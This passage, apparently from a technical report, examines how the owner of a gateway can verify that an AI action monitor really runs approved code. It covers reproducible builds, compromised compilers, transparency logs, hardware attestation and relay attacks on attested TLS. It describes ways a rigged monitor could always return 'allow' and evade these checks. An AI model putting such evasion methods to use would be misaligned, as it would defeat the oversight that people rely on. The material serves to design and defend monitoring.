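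Software for *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), regions of a processor that the hardware isolates from the operator, does much worse, although its users depend on reference values more than most. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE deployments in *They don't care about this* and could reproduce only 10. They ruled out 88 at once because the developers had not published both the source code and a reference to compare it with. Of the remaining 27, they reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help.

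The failures they traced were mostly mundane:

- One version of CCF, Microsoft's framework for confidential applications, gave the right measurement only when the researchers compiled it in a folder called /_w/CCF, which the developers had to tell them.
- Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside a TEE, came out differently on the documented version of Ubuntu. The official release came from a machine running Debian 11.
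- Special versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB generate a new certificate during each build and include it in the measurement, so no two builds ever match.
- The older version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, is signed with a key that its developers keep secret, so outsiders can't reproduce it at all.

The choice of tools made a clear difference. Only seven of the non-academic projects used Bazel, Nix or Yocto, which fix the exact version of every component, but three of those seven (43%) were reproducible, compared with 5% of the 57 projects with no identifiable build system. Ten of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed also said that they did not prioritize or consider reproducibility during development.

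A monitor built on a large language model depends on many Python packages. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites earlier work showing that downloaded packages commonly differ from their public source code, often for innocent reasons. An auditor who reads a package's public source may therefore not have read the code the monitor runs.

Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled users could check the source, rebuild the program and publish the reference value for everyone else, so the gateway's owner doesn't have to. For companies that won't show their source to outsiders, one proposal is to compile the program inside a TEE, which then signs a statement linking the source to the compiled program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to claims about properties of source code that the company never discloses.

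Model weights have no readable source. Retraining a large model would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce the same weights. An auditor can at most test the weights and publish the digest of the exact file they tested.

### When the compiler is compromised

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a more troubling problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone modifies a compiler so that it recognises the system's login program and secretly adds a password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this trick, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After compiling this version, the attacker can delete both tricks from the source code. The source code then looks clean, but compiling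 it with the compromised compiler produces another compromised compiler.

A compiler like this could also recognise the monitor's source and make the compiled monitor return "allow" whenever an action contains a certain phrase. Reproducible builds alone wouldn't reveal this, because if the developer and the auditor use the same bad compiler, they get the same bad program and their digests match.

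David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*, published in 2005, uses a second compiler to detect the attack. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s_A$ its source code, and $T$ an unrelated compiler. The auditor compiles $s_A$ twice:

$A_1 = T(s_A), \quad A_2 = A_1(s_A)$

Different compilers produced $A_1$ and $A$, so their machine code differs, but they behave the same way if $A$ does only what its source $s_A$ specifies. They should therefore produce identical output when they compile the same source. If $A$ reproduces itself when it compiles $s_A$, then $A_2$ should match $A$ bit for bit. A hidden trick in $A$ that isn't in $s_A$ would make $A_2$ and $A$ differ.

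The method assumes that $T$ doesn't contain the same trick, so an attacker would have to compromise both compilers to defeat it. The compiler's own build must also be reproducible, or harmless differences will look like an attack. A match shows only that $A$ corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read that source. Few customers of a monitoring service would go this far, but an inspector checking another state's AI projects might.

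### A published digest or a developer's signature

Most people who install software never compare digests. Their computer checks that the developer signed the program and accepts any version with a valid signature. TEEs can support both approaches. Wilde and colleagues explain that a TEE program has a measurement, which identifies its exact content, and that on Intel's hardware it also has a signer identity, which comes from the developer's public key.

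If the gateway's owner accepts only one digest, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt will make the monitor fail the check until the owner approves a new reference value. If the owner instead accepts the developer's signature, updates pass without any work, but so does anything else the developer signs. That could include an old release with a known flaw, a test version that approves everything, or a special version made for a single customer under pressure from a government. Someone who steals the developer's signing key could also produce a version that passes.

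If the operator wrote the monitor, a signature check gives the owner almost no protection, because the party under suspicion holds the signing key. A signature makes more sense when the developer is independent of the operator and the owner would trust the developer to choose the version. The owner can also combine signatures with hashes by asking an auditor to sign a list of approved digests. This is more flexible than a single digest, and the operator can't add to the list.

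### Transparency logs

If the developer publishes a digest only on its website, the site could show the gateway's owner one digest and everyone else another. The owner would then approve a version that no outsider had examined. To prevent this, the developer can publish every digest in a *transparency log*, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without being detected.

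The log is usually a Merkle tree with the entries as its blocks. The log's operator signs the root, and the gateway accepts a digest only with a proof that it is in the tree. In a log with a million entries, the proof is 20 digests, or 640 bytes. When the log grows, the operator must also prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged, so deleting or rewriting an old entry would be detectable.

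The log's operator could still keep two trees and show one to the gateway and the other to the public. Each would look consistent. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that catching this takes someone other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare the roots they have received. Some systems instead run the log's code inside a TEE. Apple's rules for web certificate logs, which work like this one, forbid operators from showing conflicting trees to different parties.

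*Attestable Audit* describes a service that logs digests along with signed claims about source releases, builds and reviews, and issues a receipt for each claim. The claims are useful because a digest in a log doesn't show that anybody has looked at the program behind it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that a log does stop an operator from deploying a malicious version and hiding it. The log protects the gateway's owner mostly through the risk of exposure, because an operator who wants to run a rigged monitor must first publish its digest, which stays on record as evidence.

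### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known deployed example is Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too large for the AI models on Apple's phones and computers. Apple committed in its announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, to putting the measurements of all code that runs on these servers in a public log. A user's device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose attested measurement matches a release in that log, so a server running unlisted software can't read the request. Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Devices may therefore use a release for some time before outsiders can inspect it.

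In October 2024, Apple released tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release, and running it on a Mac (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). Apple also offered up to $100,000 to anyone who found a way to run unattested code on the servers.

Outsiders still can't trace Apple's Private Cloud Compute software all the way from source to digest. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that researchers can't reproduce the builds. They also found that the published source checks the signature of a token sent with each request, but the servers still answered when they overwrote that signature with zeros, so the check seems to be switched off. The practical damage was small because an attacker would have needed a second valid token to exploit this, but anyone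 relying on the source alone would have been wrong about what the servers do.

Accepting any release in the log has some of the same weakness as relying on a developer's signature, because Apple decides what goes in the log. To demonstrate this, Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of the system with two image-processing programs, both with measurements in the log. The programs returned identical files for all 27 test photographs and passed the same checks, but one secretly kept about 48 KB of data for each photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of it almost perfectly. The researchers did not test Apple's own servers and do not claim that Apple does this.

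The two programs had different digests, so a client that accepted only the honest program's digest would have rejected the other program. The gateway's owner should likewise accept a logged digest only after an auditor they trust has reviewed that release.

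## Getting an honest measurement from a machine someone else runs

The gateway's owner can't detect a replaced monitor by requesting the monitor's own digest and comparing it with the reference value. The reference value is usually public, so a replacement program that always returns "allow" can store those 32 bytes and send them whenever the gateway requests the digest.

Adding a nonce makes cheating more work but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the gateway sends a fresh $n$ and requests $H(n, \mathit{code})$, which nobody could have computed in advance. The operator can keep the approved monitor on disk, including its 140 GB of weights, and run a replacement program in its place. The replacement hashes the stored files with $n$ and returns the right answer in about 70 seconds, as the real monitor would. The gateway's owner learns only that the machine has a copy of the approved files.

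In *Code Attestation for Monitor Compromise Detection*, Mifsud (2025) built a check of this kind for a monitor that runs as Java bytecode. An outside verifier sends unpredictable challenges, and the monitor answers with proofs of the code it has in memory. In tests, the prototype reliably detected changes to that code. But Mifsud notes that an attacker with enough privileges can interfere with any local checking mechanism, and a machine's operator can usually get full privileges.

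### Timing the answer

In 2004, Arvind Seshadri and colleagues proposed SWATT, in which a verifier times a small embedded device while it computes a checksum over its memory in an unpredictable order. Altered code that keeps a copy of the original bytes has to redirect some reads to that copy, which causes a delay the verifier can detect.

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), applied the idea to an ordinary PC:

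1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. A small program on the PC uses the nonce to compute a checksum over its own instructions.
3. The verifier, which has a copy of that program, checks both the checksum and the time.
4. If both are right, the small program hashes a larger program together with the nonce, sends the result and starts the larger program.

The margins were tiny. The cheapest attack that Seshadri and colleagues found added 0.6 processor cycles to each pass of the checksum loop. An attacker might also save up to 0.25 milliseconds on the network and a little more by loading data into the processor's cache beforehand. The loop therefore has to run long enough for the lost time to exceed these savings. With a clock speed $c$, a possible saving $a$ and an overhead of $o$ cycles per pass, the number of passes $N$ must satisfy

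$N > \frac{c \cdot a}{o} = \frac{2.8 \times 10^9 \times 0.0002516}{0.6} \approx 1.17 \text{ million}$

The researchers used 2.5 million passes to allow for variations in network delay. The computation took about 49 milliseconds, and cheating added about half a millisecond. They tested the system for two hours at each of two locations on the same local network. Every tampered answer arrived too late, but so did 5 of the 60 honest answers at one location.

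A slightly faster processor can easily hide a slowdown of about 1%. Pioneer therefore assumes that the verifier knows the exact processor model, clock speed and memory latency, and that the machine can't get help from another computer during the check. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the two machines with a cable, or setting up the network so that packets can reach only the verifier.

The gateway's owner can't do either. More passes can make up for a longer network delay. For a delay of 20 milliseconds, the formula gives about 93 million passes, or just under two seconds of computing. The main problem is a faster computer in the next rack, which saves time on every pass, so adding passes doesn't expose it. *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial v7* therefore limits the method to networks in which the verifier and the device connect directly. Pioneer also covers only a self-contained program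 that calls no other software on the machine, which rules out a language model that needs an operating system and a GPU.

*Pioneer and Virtualization*, a 2005 blog post from the month the Pioneer paper was presented, argued that VMware's virtual machine software already proved Pioneer could fail. *Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, also says that Pioneer doesn't protect against attackers who control the hypervisor. It adds that other researchers had defeated Pioneer by desynchronizing the processor's address tables, so that the processor reads the original code at an address but executes altered code there.

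*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) describes attacks on SWATT and similar schemes, all carried out on commercially available sensors. One attack uses return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the legitimate code to do something malicious. Another compresses the original program to make room for the attacker's code, which unpacks the original and hashes it when a challenge arrives. Compression frees between 12% and 47% of the program's space, according to *Code Attestation with Compressed Instruction Code* (Vetter and Westhoff, 2011). It also defeats an earlier defense, in which designers filled spare memory with random data to leave no room for malicious code.

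Vetter and Westhoff propose storing the program in compressed form from the start, so that an attacker gains little by compressing it again. Their scheme needs a modified microcontroller, and they concede that it makes sense only if it offers better value than tamper-resistant hardware. Timing may still be useful for older embedded devices without such hardware. Surminski developed a version called RealSWATT for devices with strict real-time requirements. For a server in the operator's own data centre, the measurement has to come from hardware that the operator can't reprogram.

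### A chain of measurements

The hardware approach starts with a *root of trust*, a part of the machine that the operator can't change, which hashes the next program before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document also known as RFC 9334, gives the example of a device with code in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. An altered program can't falsify its own digest, because the program before it has already recorded it.

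The machine has to keep these measurements where later programs can't overwrite them. It uses a register that software can't set to a chosen value. Software can only *extend* the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement:

$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \parallel m)$

The symbol $\parallel$ means that the machine joins the two values end to end. Suppose $m_1$ is the digest of the bootloader, $m_2$ that of the operating system and $m_3$ that of the monitor's manifest. The register starts at zero when the machine restarts:

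$r_0 = 0$

$r_1 = H(r_0 \parallel m_1)$

$r_2 = H(r_1 \parallel m_2)$

$r_3 = H(r_2 \parallel m_3)$

The gateway's owner knows the three approved digests and can compute $r_3$ independently. If the operator replaces only the monitor, the approved operating system measures the replacement as $m_3'$, and the register ends at $H(r_2 \parallel m_3')$ instead of $r_3$.

A cleverer operator alters the operating system so that it always records $m_3$, whatever monitor it loads. But the bootloader measured the altered operating system before starting it, so the register already holds a different value:

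$r_2' = H(r_1 \parallel m_2')$

$r_3' = H(r_2' \parallel m_3) \neq r_3$

To hide the change, the altered system would have to find some $x$ for which $H(r_2' \parallel x) = r_3$. This is infeasible with SHA-256. Extending the register several times doesn't help, because the last extension always poses the same problem. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the root of trust then measures everything again.

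The verifier can't tell from a wrong final value which program changed, so machines usually also send a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the final value from the log and checks that it matches the one in the register. If someone has removed, changed or reordered an entry, the values won't match, so the log doesn't need its own signature.

The measurement can be trusted only if the hash function is secure. Early versions of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs and servers, used SHA-1. Seshadri and colleagues pointed out that switching to a safer function meant replacing the hardware. Newer TPMs support SHA-256.

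### Secure boot and measured boot

With *secure boot*, each program checks the next one's signature and refuses to start it if the signature is missing or wrong. With *measured boot*, each program records the next one's digest and starts it whatever the digest is.

Secure boot stops the operator from starting a rigged operating system, unless the operator can turn secure boot off or add a signing key, as a server's owner often can. Measured boot lets the rigged system run, but the register ends up with a value that the gateway's owner doesn't expect.

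Secure boot alone gives the gateway's owner nothing to check, because it happens entirely inside the operator's machine. Like any signature check, it also lets old, flawed releases through. The remote check therefore needs measured boot. Secure boot is still worth having, because it can keep a bad system from running, and many machines include its settings in their measurements.

### The smallest complete report

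The register is inside the operator's machine, so the gateway's owner needs a signed copy of its contents, called an *attestation report*. One of the simplest formats comes from Keystone, an open-source framework for building trusted execution environments (TEEs) on RISC-V processors. Keystone runs each protected application in an isolated region called an enclave. A small privileged program called the security monitor, or SM, keeps the enclaves separate from everything else. (The classifier in the running example would run inside an enclave and has nothing to do with the SM.)

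Keystone's *Attestation* describes two signed reports, one about the SM and one about the enclave:

$R_{SM} = (h_{SM},\ pk_A), \quad \sigma_{SM} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_D, R_{SM})$

$R_E = (h_E,\ \mathit{data}), \quad \sigma_E = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_A, R_E)$

The device's root key $sk_D$ signs the SM's hash $h_{SM}$ and public key $pk_A$. The matching private key $sk_A$ then signs the enclave's hash at startup, $h_E$, and up to 1 KB of data that the enclave supplies. Both signatures use Ed25519.

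To check the reports, the gateway's owner first verifies $\sigma_{SM}$ with the device's public key and compares $h_{SM}$ with the expected hash of the SM. This establishes that $pk_A$ belongs to an unmodified SM, which matters because a modified SM could sign a false enclave hash. The owner then verifies $\sigma_E$ with $pk_A$ and compares $h_E$ with the expected hash of the monitor's enclave. Keystone has no separate nonce field, so the enclave has to copy the gateway's nonce into the data block. The same block can help connect the report to the monitor's key.

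Keystone can't protect the root key on its own, so it requires hardware that lets only the bootloader and the security monitor (SM) access the key. The project's source files include a fixed key pair that developers can build into the bootloader for testing. Anyone with those files can forge a report from a device that uses this test key, so the gateway must never accept it.

The documentation's method for finding the expected enclave hash is rather manual. A developer runs the application in an emulator, prints the hash from the resulting report and saves it. The gateway's owner or an auditor should do this on a machine they control instead of copying the hash from the operator's machine.

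### Checking a commercial report

Commercial reports contain more fields. The report that AMD's processors produce for a protected virtual machine includes these, among others:

| Field | What the verifier requires | What the operator could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The reference value for the approved software | Start a different program |
| Report data | The gateway's nonce, or a digest that includes it | Replay a report from before a change |
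| Policy | Debugging switched off | Use the debugging functions to read or change the monitor's memory |
| Firmware versions | At least the oldest version without known flaws | Exploit a flaw that AMD has already fixed |
| Chip identifier | A chip on the approved list, if there is one | Use a key that somebody extracted from another chip |
| Signature | A valid signature from a genuine chip's key | Write the whole report by hand |

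The verifier checks the report in five steps:

1. It follows the certificate chain from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key, and makes sure that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
2. It checks the report's signature with the chip's public key.
3. It looks for the nonce that the gateway has just sent.
4. It compares the firmware versions with the minimum that the gateway's owner accepts.
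5. It compares the measurement with the reference value and rejects the report if the policy allows debugging.

With the certificate chain, the owner needs to get only the manufacturer's root key from a reliable source, rather than every chip's public key. The root key signs an intermediate key, which signs each chip's key.

A chip with flawed firmware can still sign a valid report, so manufacturers tie the signing key to the firmware. *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild* (Christer and Rezabek) reports that AMD bases the key on a secret unique to the chip and on the current firmware versions, so the chip signs with a different key after an update. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes another arrangement, in which the manufacturer certifies a key for each device and that key certifies a second key for the particular firmware.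 The second key's certificate contains the firmware's measurement.

Google's scheduler runs these checks before it gives a data centre machine any work. It sends a challenge to each root of trust in the machine and compares the signed responses with a policy for that machine, which lists the expected hardware, firmware and boot measurements. Google signs the policy and stores it on the machine, so the scheduler doesn't depend on a database being available. A revocation number prevents the machine from presenting an old policy.

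A machine that fails the check gets no work, and an automated system tries to reinstall its software. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software updates, though an attack could also cause them. Likewise, if the gateway stops whenever a report fails, the usual cause will probably be that someone updated the monitor without publishing a new reference value.

The check takes little time. NVIDIA says attestation for its GPUs is typically a one-time step at startup that doesn't delay individual requests. The gateway can likewise check a report when it connects to the monitor and then accept many verdicts. But a report from startup can't show what happens to the monitor afterwards.

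### TPMs, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Attestation works in much the same way on every major platform, but the platforms differ in what they measure and who vouches for the result:

| Platform | What takes the measurement | What it covers | Whose root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Each program in the boot sequence | Software from the machine's firmware upwards | The TPM's manufacturer |
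| Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module | A virtual machine's starting memory, plus later additions | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A separate security processor on the chip | A virtual machine's starting memory | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's hypervisor | The enclave's image | Amazon |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's own root of trust | The GPU's firmware and settings | NVIDIA |

Birkholz and colleagues explain that a TPM is passive and relies on another component to supply measurements. It stores them in registers and signs the contents together with a nonce. The measurements cover everything beneath the monitor, including the operator's firmware and operating system, so any update to these can change the result. A TPM also doesn't isolate the monitor, so an administrator can start the approved software, obtain a valid report and then change the monitor in memory.

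*Confidential virtual machines* encrypt their memory and keep the operator's hypervisor out of it. They also remove the need to measure most of the operator's software. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

Christer and Rezabek describe a two-stage process for TDX. Intel's TDX module first has the processor produce a report that only the same machine can check. A special enclave then checks that report and replaces its local authentication code with a signature that anyone can verify. With SEV-SNP, the virtual machine itself sends a request to the security processor. The hypervisor relays the message but can't read it or change it without detection.

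On both platforms, the hardware measures only what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, which may be little more than firmware. The operating system, the monitor and its 140 GB of weights may load from disk later. If nothing measures these files, the operator can swap them without changing the report. The firmware therefore has to measure or check what it loads next. TDX provides extra registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend as it loads more code and data. On SEV-SNP, a common solution is to include the kernel's digest in the starting memory and have the firmware refuse any other kernel. A program that has already been measured can then hash the weights file and compare the result with the auditor's manifest before loading the model.

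Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that a customer splits off from a machine it rents in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's hypervisor measures the enclave's image and records separate digests for the whole image, the kernel and the application. The signed document that contains these digests also has room for a nonce, a public key and other data. If the customer starts an enclave in debugging mode, the digests are all zeros. If a developer copied the gateway's reference values from an enclave in that mode, the gateway would accept any program running in debugging mode.

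A large classifier normally runs on GPUs, so a report about the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture. Its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with a TDX or SEV-SNP report from the main processor. Both are necessary because the GPU's report covers its own firmware and settings but not the model running on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI companies, notes that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's TEE. A genuine GPU therefore can't make up for a failure of that TEE.

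In NVIDIA's own tests with a 397-billion-parameter model, protecting the GPUs reduced output per GPU by 1% to 7.5%. At least on recent hardware, an operator can't easily cite computing expense as a reason for refusing to run the monitor this way.

### Who checks the report

Birkholz and colleagues name the roles involved. In the running example, the machine that runs the monitor is the *attester*, and the gateway acts for its owner, the *relying party*. The chipmaker is an *endorser*, which vouches for the hardware, and the auditor who publishes the expected digest is a *reference value provider*. The *verifier* uses the endorsements and reference values to decide whether the report is acceptable. One organisation can have several of these roles.

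The gateway's owner can run the verifier or use a service. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of using a service, and name them after everyday procedures:

- In the *passport model*, the monitor's machine sends its report to the verifier and receives a signed result, often called a token. It then shows the token to the gateway, and can show the same token to others.
- In the *background-check model*, the monitor's machine sends its report to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result.

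Either way, the gateway needs only the service's public key and a program that can read the service's results. It doesn't have to parse the report formats of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA or keep track of their certificates and firmware updates. With tokens, the gateway can also keep connecting to the monitor during an outage at the service, as long as the monitor's token is still valid.

A separate verification service adds another party that can lie or make mistakes. An intruder who takes over the service can have it approve a machine running any software. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party could first require the verifier to attest its own software. This helps, but somebody has to check that report too, so the gateway's owner still needs their own verifier for at least one machine.

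A token can also be accurate without showing that the right monitor is running. If the service confirms only that a report came from a genuine Intel processor with current firmware, the operator could run a replacement monitor on the same hardware and get a valid token for it. The gateway must therefore compare the measurement in the token with the auditor's reference value, or give the service that value and require it to reject any other.

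For a gateway that controls dangerous actions, the owner should probably run the verifier, since the program is small and checks a report only when a connection opens. If the owner uses a service instead, the operator must not run it. The owner should also keep the original reports so that an auditor can later check whether the service approved something it shouldn't have.

### Who remains to be trusted

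Even if the owner runs the verifier and an auditor has approved the software, the measurement can be trusted only if the chipmaker can. The chipmaker could certify a key that isn't inside any chip, and whoever had that key could sign a report with any measurement. The gateway couldn't distinguish that report from a real one. A government could order the company to do this, and a thief who stole one of its certificate keys could do it too. Christer and Rezabek acknowledge that their analysis assumes a fully trustworthy manufacturer. They also point out that the designs are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily assess them.

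The owner can limit some of the danger by accepting only particular chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that stores the keys of individual devices instead of the manufacturer's key. If the operator has 20 monitoring servers, the gateway can accept reports from their chips and reject reports from any other chip, even a genuine one. Google does something similar by listing each root of trust's unique identity in the machine's policy. This protects against a key extracted from a chip somewhere else, but not against one of the 20 accepted chips measuring software incorrectly. The operator could also physically attack the chips, since they are in its own building, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

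With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon makes the hardware, runs the cloud and signs the report. This can work well if the operator is an ordinary Amazon customer, because the customer doesn't control the hypervisor. If Amazon runs the monitor and the gateway's owner doesn't trust Amazon, the report gives the owner little assurance.

An owner who doesn't want to depend on one chipmaker could run two monitors, one on Intel hardware and one on AMD hardware, and require both to allow an action. A dishonest chipmaker could then block an action but couldn't get it approved unless the other monitor also allowed it. Governments that want to check each other's AI projects have a harder problem. If both available chipmakers are in one of the countries, the other country has little reason to accept either company's signature.

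## Tying the attested code to the connection

Suppose the gateway connects to the monitor, sends a nonce and receives an attestation report that passes every check. The report shows that an approved monitor is running somewhere, but not that the gateway's connection ends at that monitor. The operator could run the approved monitor on one machine, connect the gateway to a program on another machine that always answers "allow", and have that program forward the approved monitor's report.

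Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Computer*, and called it a cuckoo attack. In Parno's example, malware on a user's computer forwards the request for a report to a TPM in a different computer. That TPM reports correctly on its own machine, and the user mistakes the answer for a report on the computer in front of them. One of Parno's remedies was a sticker on the computer's case with a digest of its TPM's key. The gateway's owner can't inspect a case in the operator's data centre, so the gateway needs a way to check over the network that the report describes the machine it is connected to.

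### Putting the monitor's key in the report

The usual remedy uses *report data*, a field in the attestation report that the attested program fills in itself. On AMD and Intel processors, the field holds 64 bytes, enough for a SHA-256 digest.

1. After launch, the monitor generates a key pair $(sk_M, pk_M)$ inside the TEE and keeps $sk_M$ there.
2. The gateway connects and sends a nonce $n$.
3. The monitor computes $b = H(\text{label}, pk_M, n)$ and requests a report with $b$ in the report data.
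4. The monitor sends the report and $pk_M$. The gateway checks the report, computes $b$ independently and compares the two values.
5. The monitor signs the opening messages of the connection with $sk_M$, and the gateway checks the signature with $pk_M$.

An impostor who forwards the monitor's report fails at least one check:

| What the impostor tries | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| Send the report with the impostor's own public key | The digest of that key doesn't match the report data |
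| Change the report data to fit the impostor's key | The chip's signature on the report is no longer valid |
| Send the report with the monitor's public key | The impostor can't sign the connection's opening messages without $sk_M$ |
| Send an old report | The digest doesn't include the new nonce |

The chip signs the report data without interpreting it, so the connection between the key and the code depends on what the approved code does. An auditor has to confirm that the monitor generates its own key and never puts anyone else's in the report data. If the operator supplies the key in a settings file, the report will look the same, but the operator will have a copy of the key.

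A valid report also can't show that the key is hard to guess. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A monitor that relied only on those numbers could generate a weak key and still get a valid report for it, though Sardar and colleagues don't claim that the flaw broke any particular product.

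The gateway's own code can also have flaws. In August 2026 Cocos AI, a system for running AI programs in confidential virtual machines, published an advisory about a flaw in its check of AMD reports. The check could accept a report with empty or missing report data, and such a report isn't tied to any key.

### Attestation before, during or after the TLS handshake

Most designs combine these steps with TLS, an approach called *attested TLS*. TLS 1.3 opens with a handshake in which each side sends a temporary public value called a key share. The client sends $g^x$ and the server sends $g^y$. Each side combines its own secret exponent with the other's share to get $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper can't compute. From this they derive keys for the rest of the handshake, and then new keys for the application's data.

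Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, sorts the designs by when the chip signs the report:

- *Pre-handshake attestation* happens before the connection. In Intel's RA-TLS, as Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-TLS*, the report sits inside the server's certificate. The TLS protocol doesn't change, but the report can't include a nonce from a connection that doesn't exist yet. Sardar (2025) therefore lists the lack of freshness for each connection as a general limitation.
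- *Intra-handshake attestation* happens during the handshake. The client can send a nonce in its opening message and receive a fresh report without an additional round trip, but this requires changes to TLS. Two products found an awkward way around that by putting the nonce in a field meant for the server's hostname.
- *Post-handshake attestation* happens once the encrypted connection exists. It leaves TLS alone and can be repeated on the same connection, but it takes another exchange of messages.

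### What the formal analyses found

Muhammad Usama Sardar and several co-authors tested such designs with ProVerif. Given a description of a protocol, an attacker's abilities and a security property, this program tries to prove the property or find a sequence of messages that violates it. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable unless the researchers give the attacker a key, so a failure points to a flaw in the protocol's design.

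*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and an IETF draft for intra-handshake attestation. Both use attestation in place of the server's certified identity, so the client can check what software is at the other end but not whose machine it is running on. An attacker who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. The gateway could be connected to another company's copy of the monitor, which would judge the actions properly, but the agent's emails and database writes would go to the wrong company.

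The consequences are worse if the attacker can also forge reports with the attestation key of any one machine that the gateway would accept, wherever in the world that machine is. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) includes such a key in its definition of a *diversion attack*.

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet then analysed intra-handshake designs in which they had already fixed the diversion problem. They wanted to know whether a report that the client accepts must belong to the client's own connection. If the client accepts report $e$ on a connection with secret $s$, and the server produced $e$ on a connection with secret $s'$, the two secrets should be equal:

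$\forall e, s, s': \ \mathrm{Accept}(e, s) \wedge \mathrm{Attest}(e, s') \Rightarrow s = s'$

They tested this for three secrets: the shared value $g^{xy}$, the client's handshake key and the client's key for application data. The last is the most demanding test, and a protocol that passes it also passes the other two. The model covered connections in which only the server authenticates itself, but not those that start from a previously shared key.

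Sardar and colleagues tried seven choices of report data, and they report that all seven allow a *relay attack*, in which the client accepts a genuine report from a different machine. Four of the choices were single values: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and the "early exporter", which TLS derives here from the client's opening message. The other three combined the attestation nonce with the exporter, with the public key, or with both. None of the seven includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The researchers doubt that even a better choice would let intra-handshake attestation alone tie a report to the application key, because the server produces the report before that key exists.

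What an attacker needs varies considerably:

| Missing protection | What the attacker must already have | What the gateway could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Server's identity not checked | Control of the network | The approved monitor on somebody else's machine |
| Server's identity not checked (diversion) | Control of the network and the attestation key of any one accepted machine | Any program on a machine the attacker chooses |
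| Report tied only to a nonce (relay) | A position between the gateway and a genuine monitor that will answer the nonce | The attacker's machine, with the genuine monitor's report |
| Report tied to a nonce and the server's public key (relay) | The same position and the server's temporary TLS private key | The attacker's machine, with the genuine monitor's report |

The last row describes CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key, for example through physical access or by exploiting information the processor leaks. There was no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as highly complex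 and dependent on local access. The need for local access makes the attack harder for outsiders, but the operator in the running example has the machine in its own building.

Other products had the same weakness. Sardar and colleagues list Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's AI service. In April, Sardar had described Meta's design as using only the client's TLS nonce, which would put it in the third row of the table. Sardar also noted that an extensive review by the security firm Trail of Bits had missed the problem. By September, Sardar and colleagues listed an updated specification from Meta that uses an attestation nonce and the server's public key, but they still considered both Meta's service and Contrast vulnerable.

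Several developers have confirmed the findings. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the relay problem in its own product. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July 2026, and the IETF draft was withdrawn that month. Privasys, which makes software for attested connections, published advisories in September and moved to post-handshake attestation.

Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries against intra-handshake attestation, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw. Another concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, a different problem from relaying a report.

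Press coverage made the CVE sound broader than it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* connects it to Meta and Contrast but doesn't mention that the attacker needs a stolen private key. A reader could easily conclude that anyone on the network can impersonate an attested server. The flaw in the CVE doesn't allow that, though a design that ties the report only to a nonce may.

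### Attesting after the handshake

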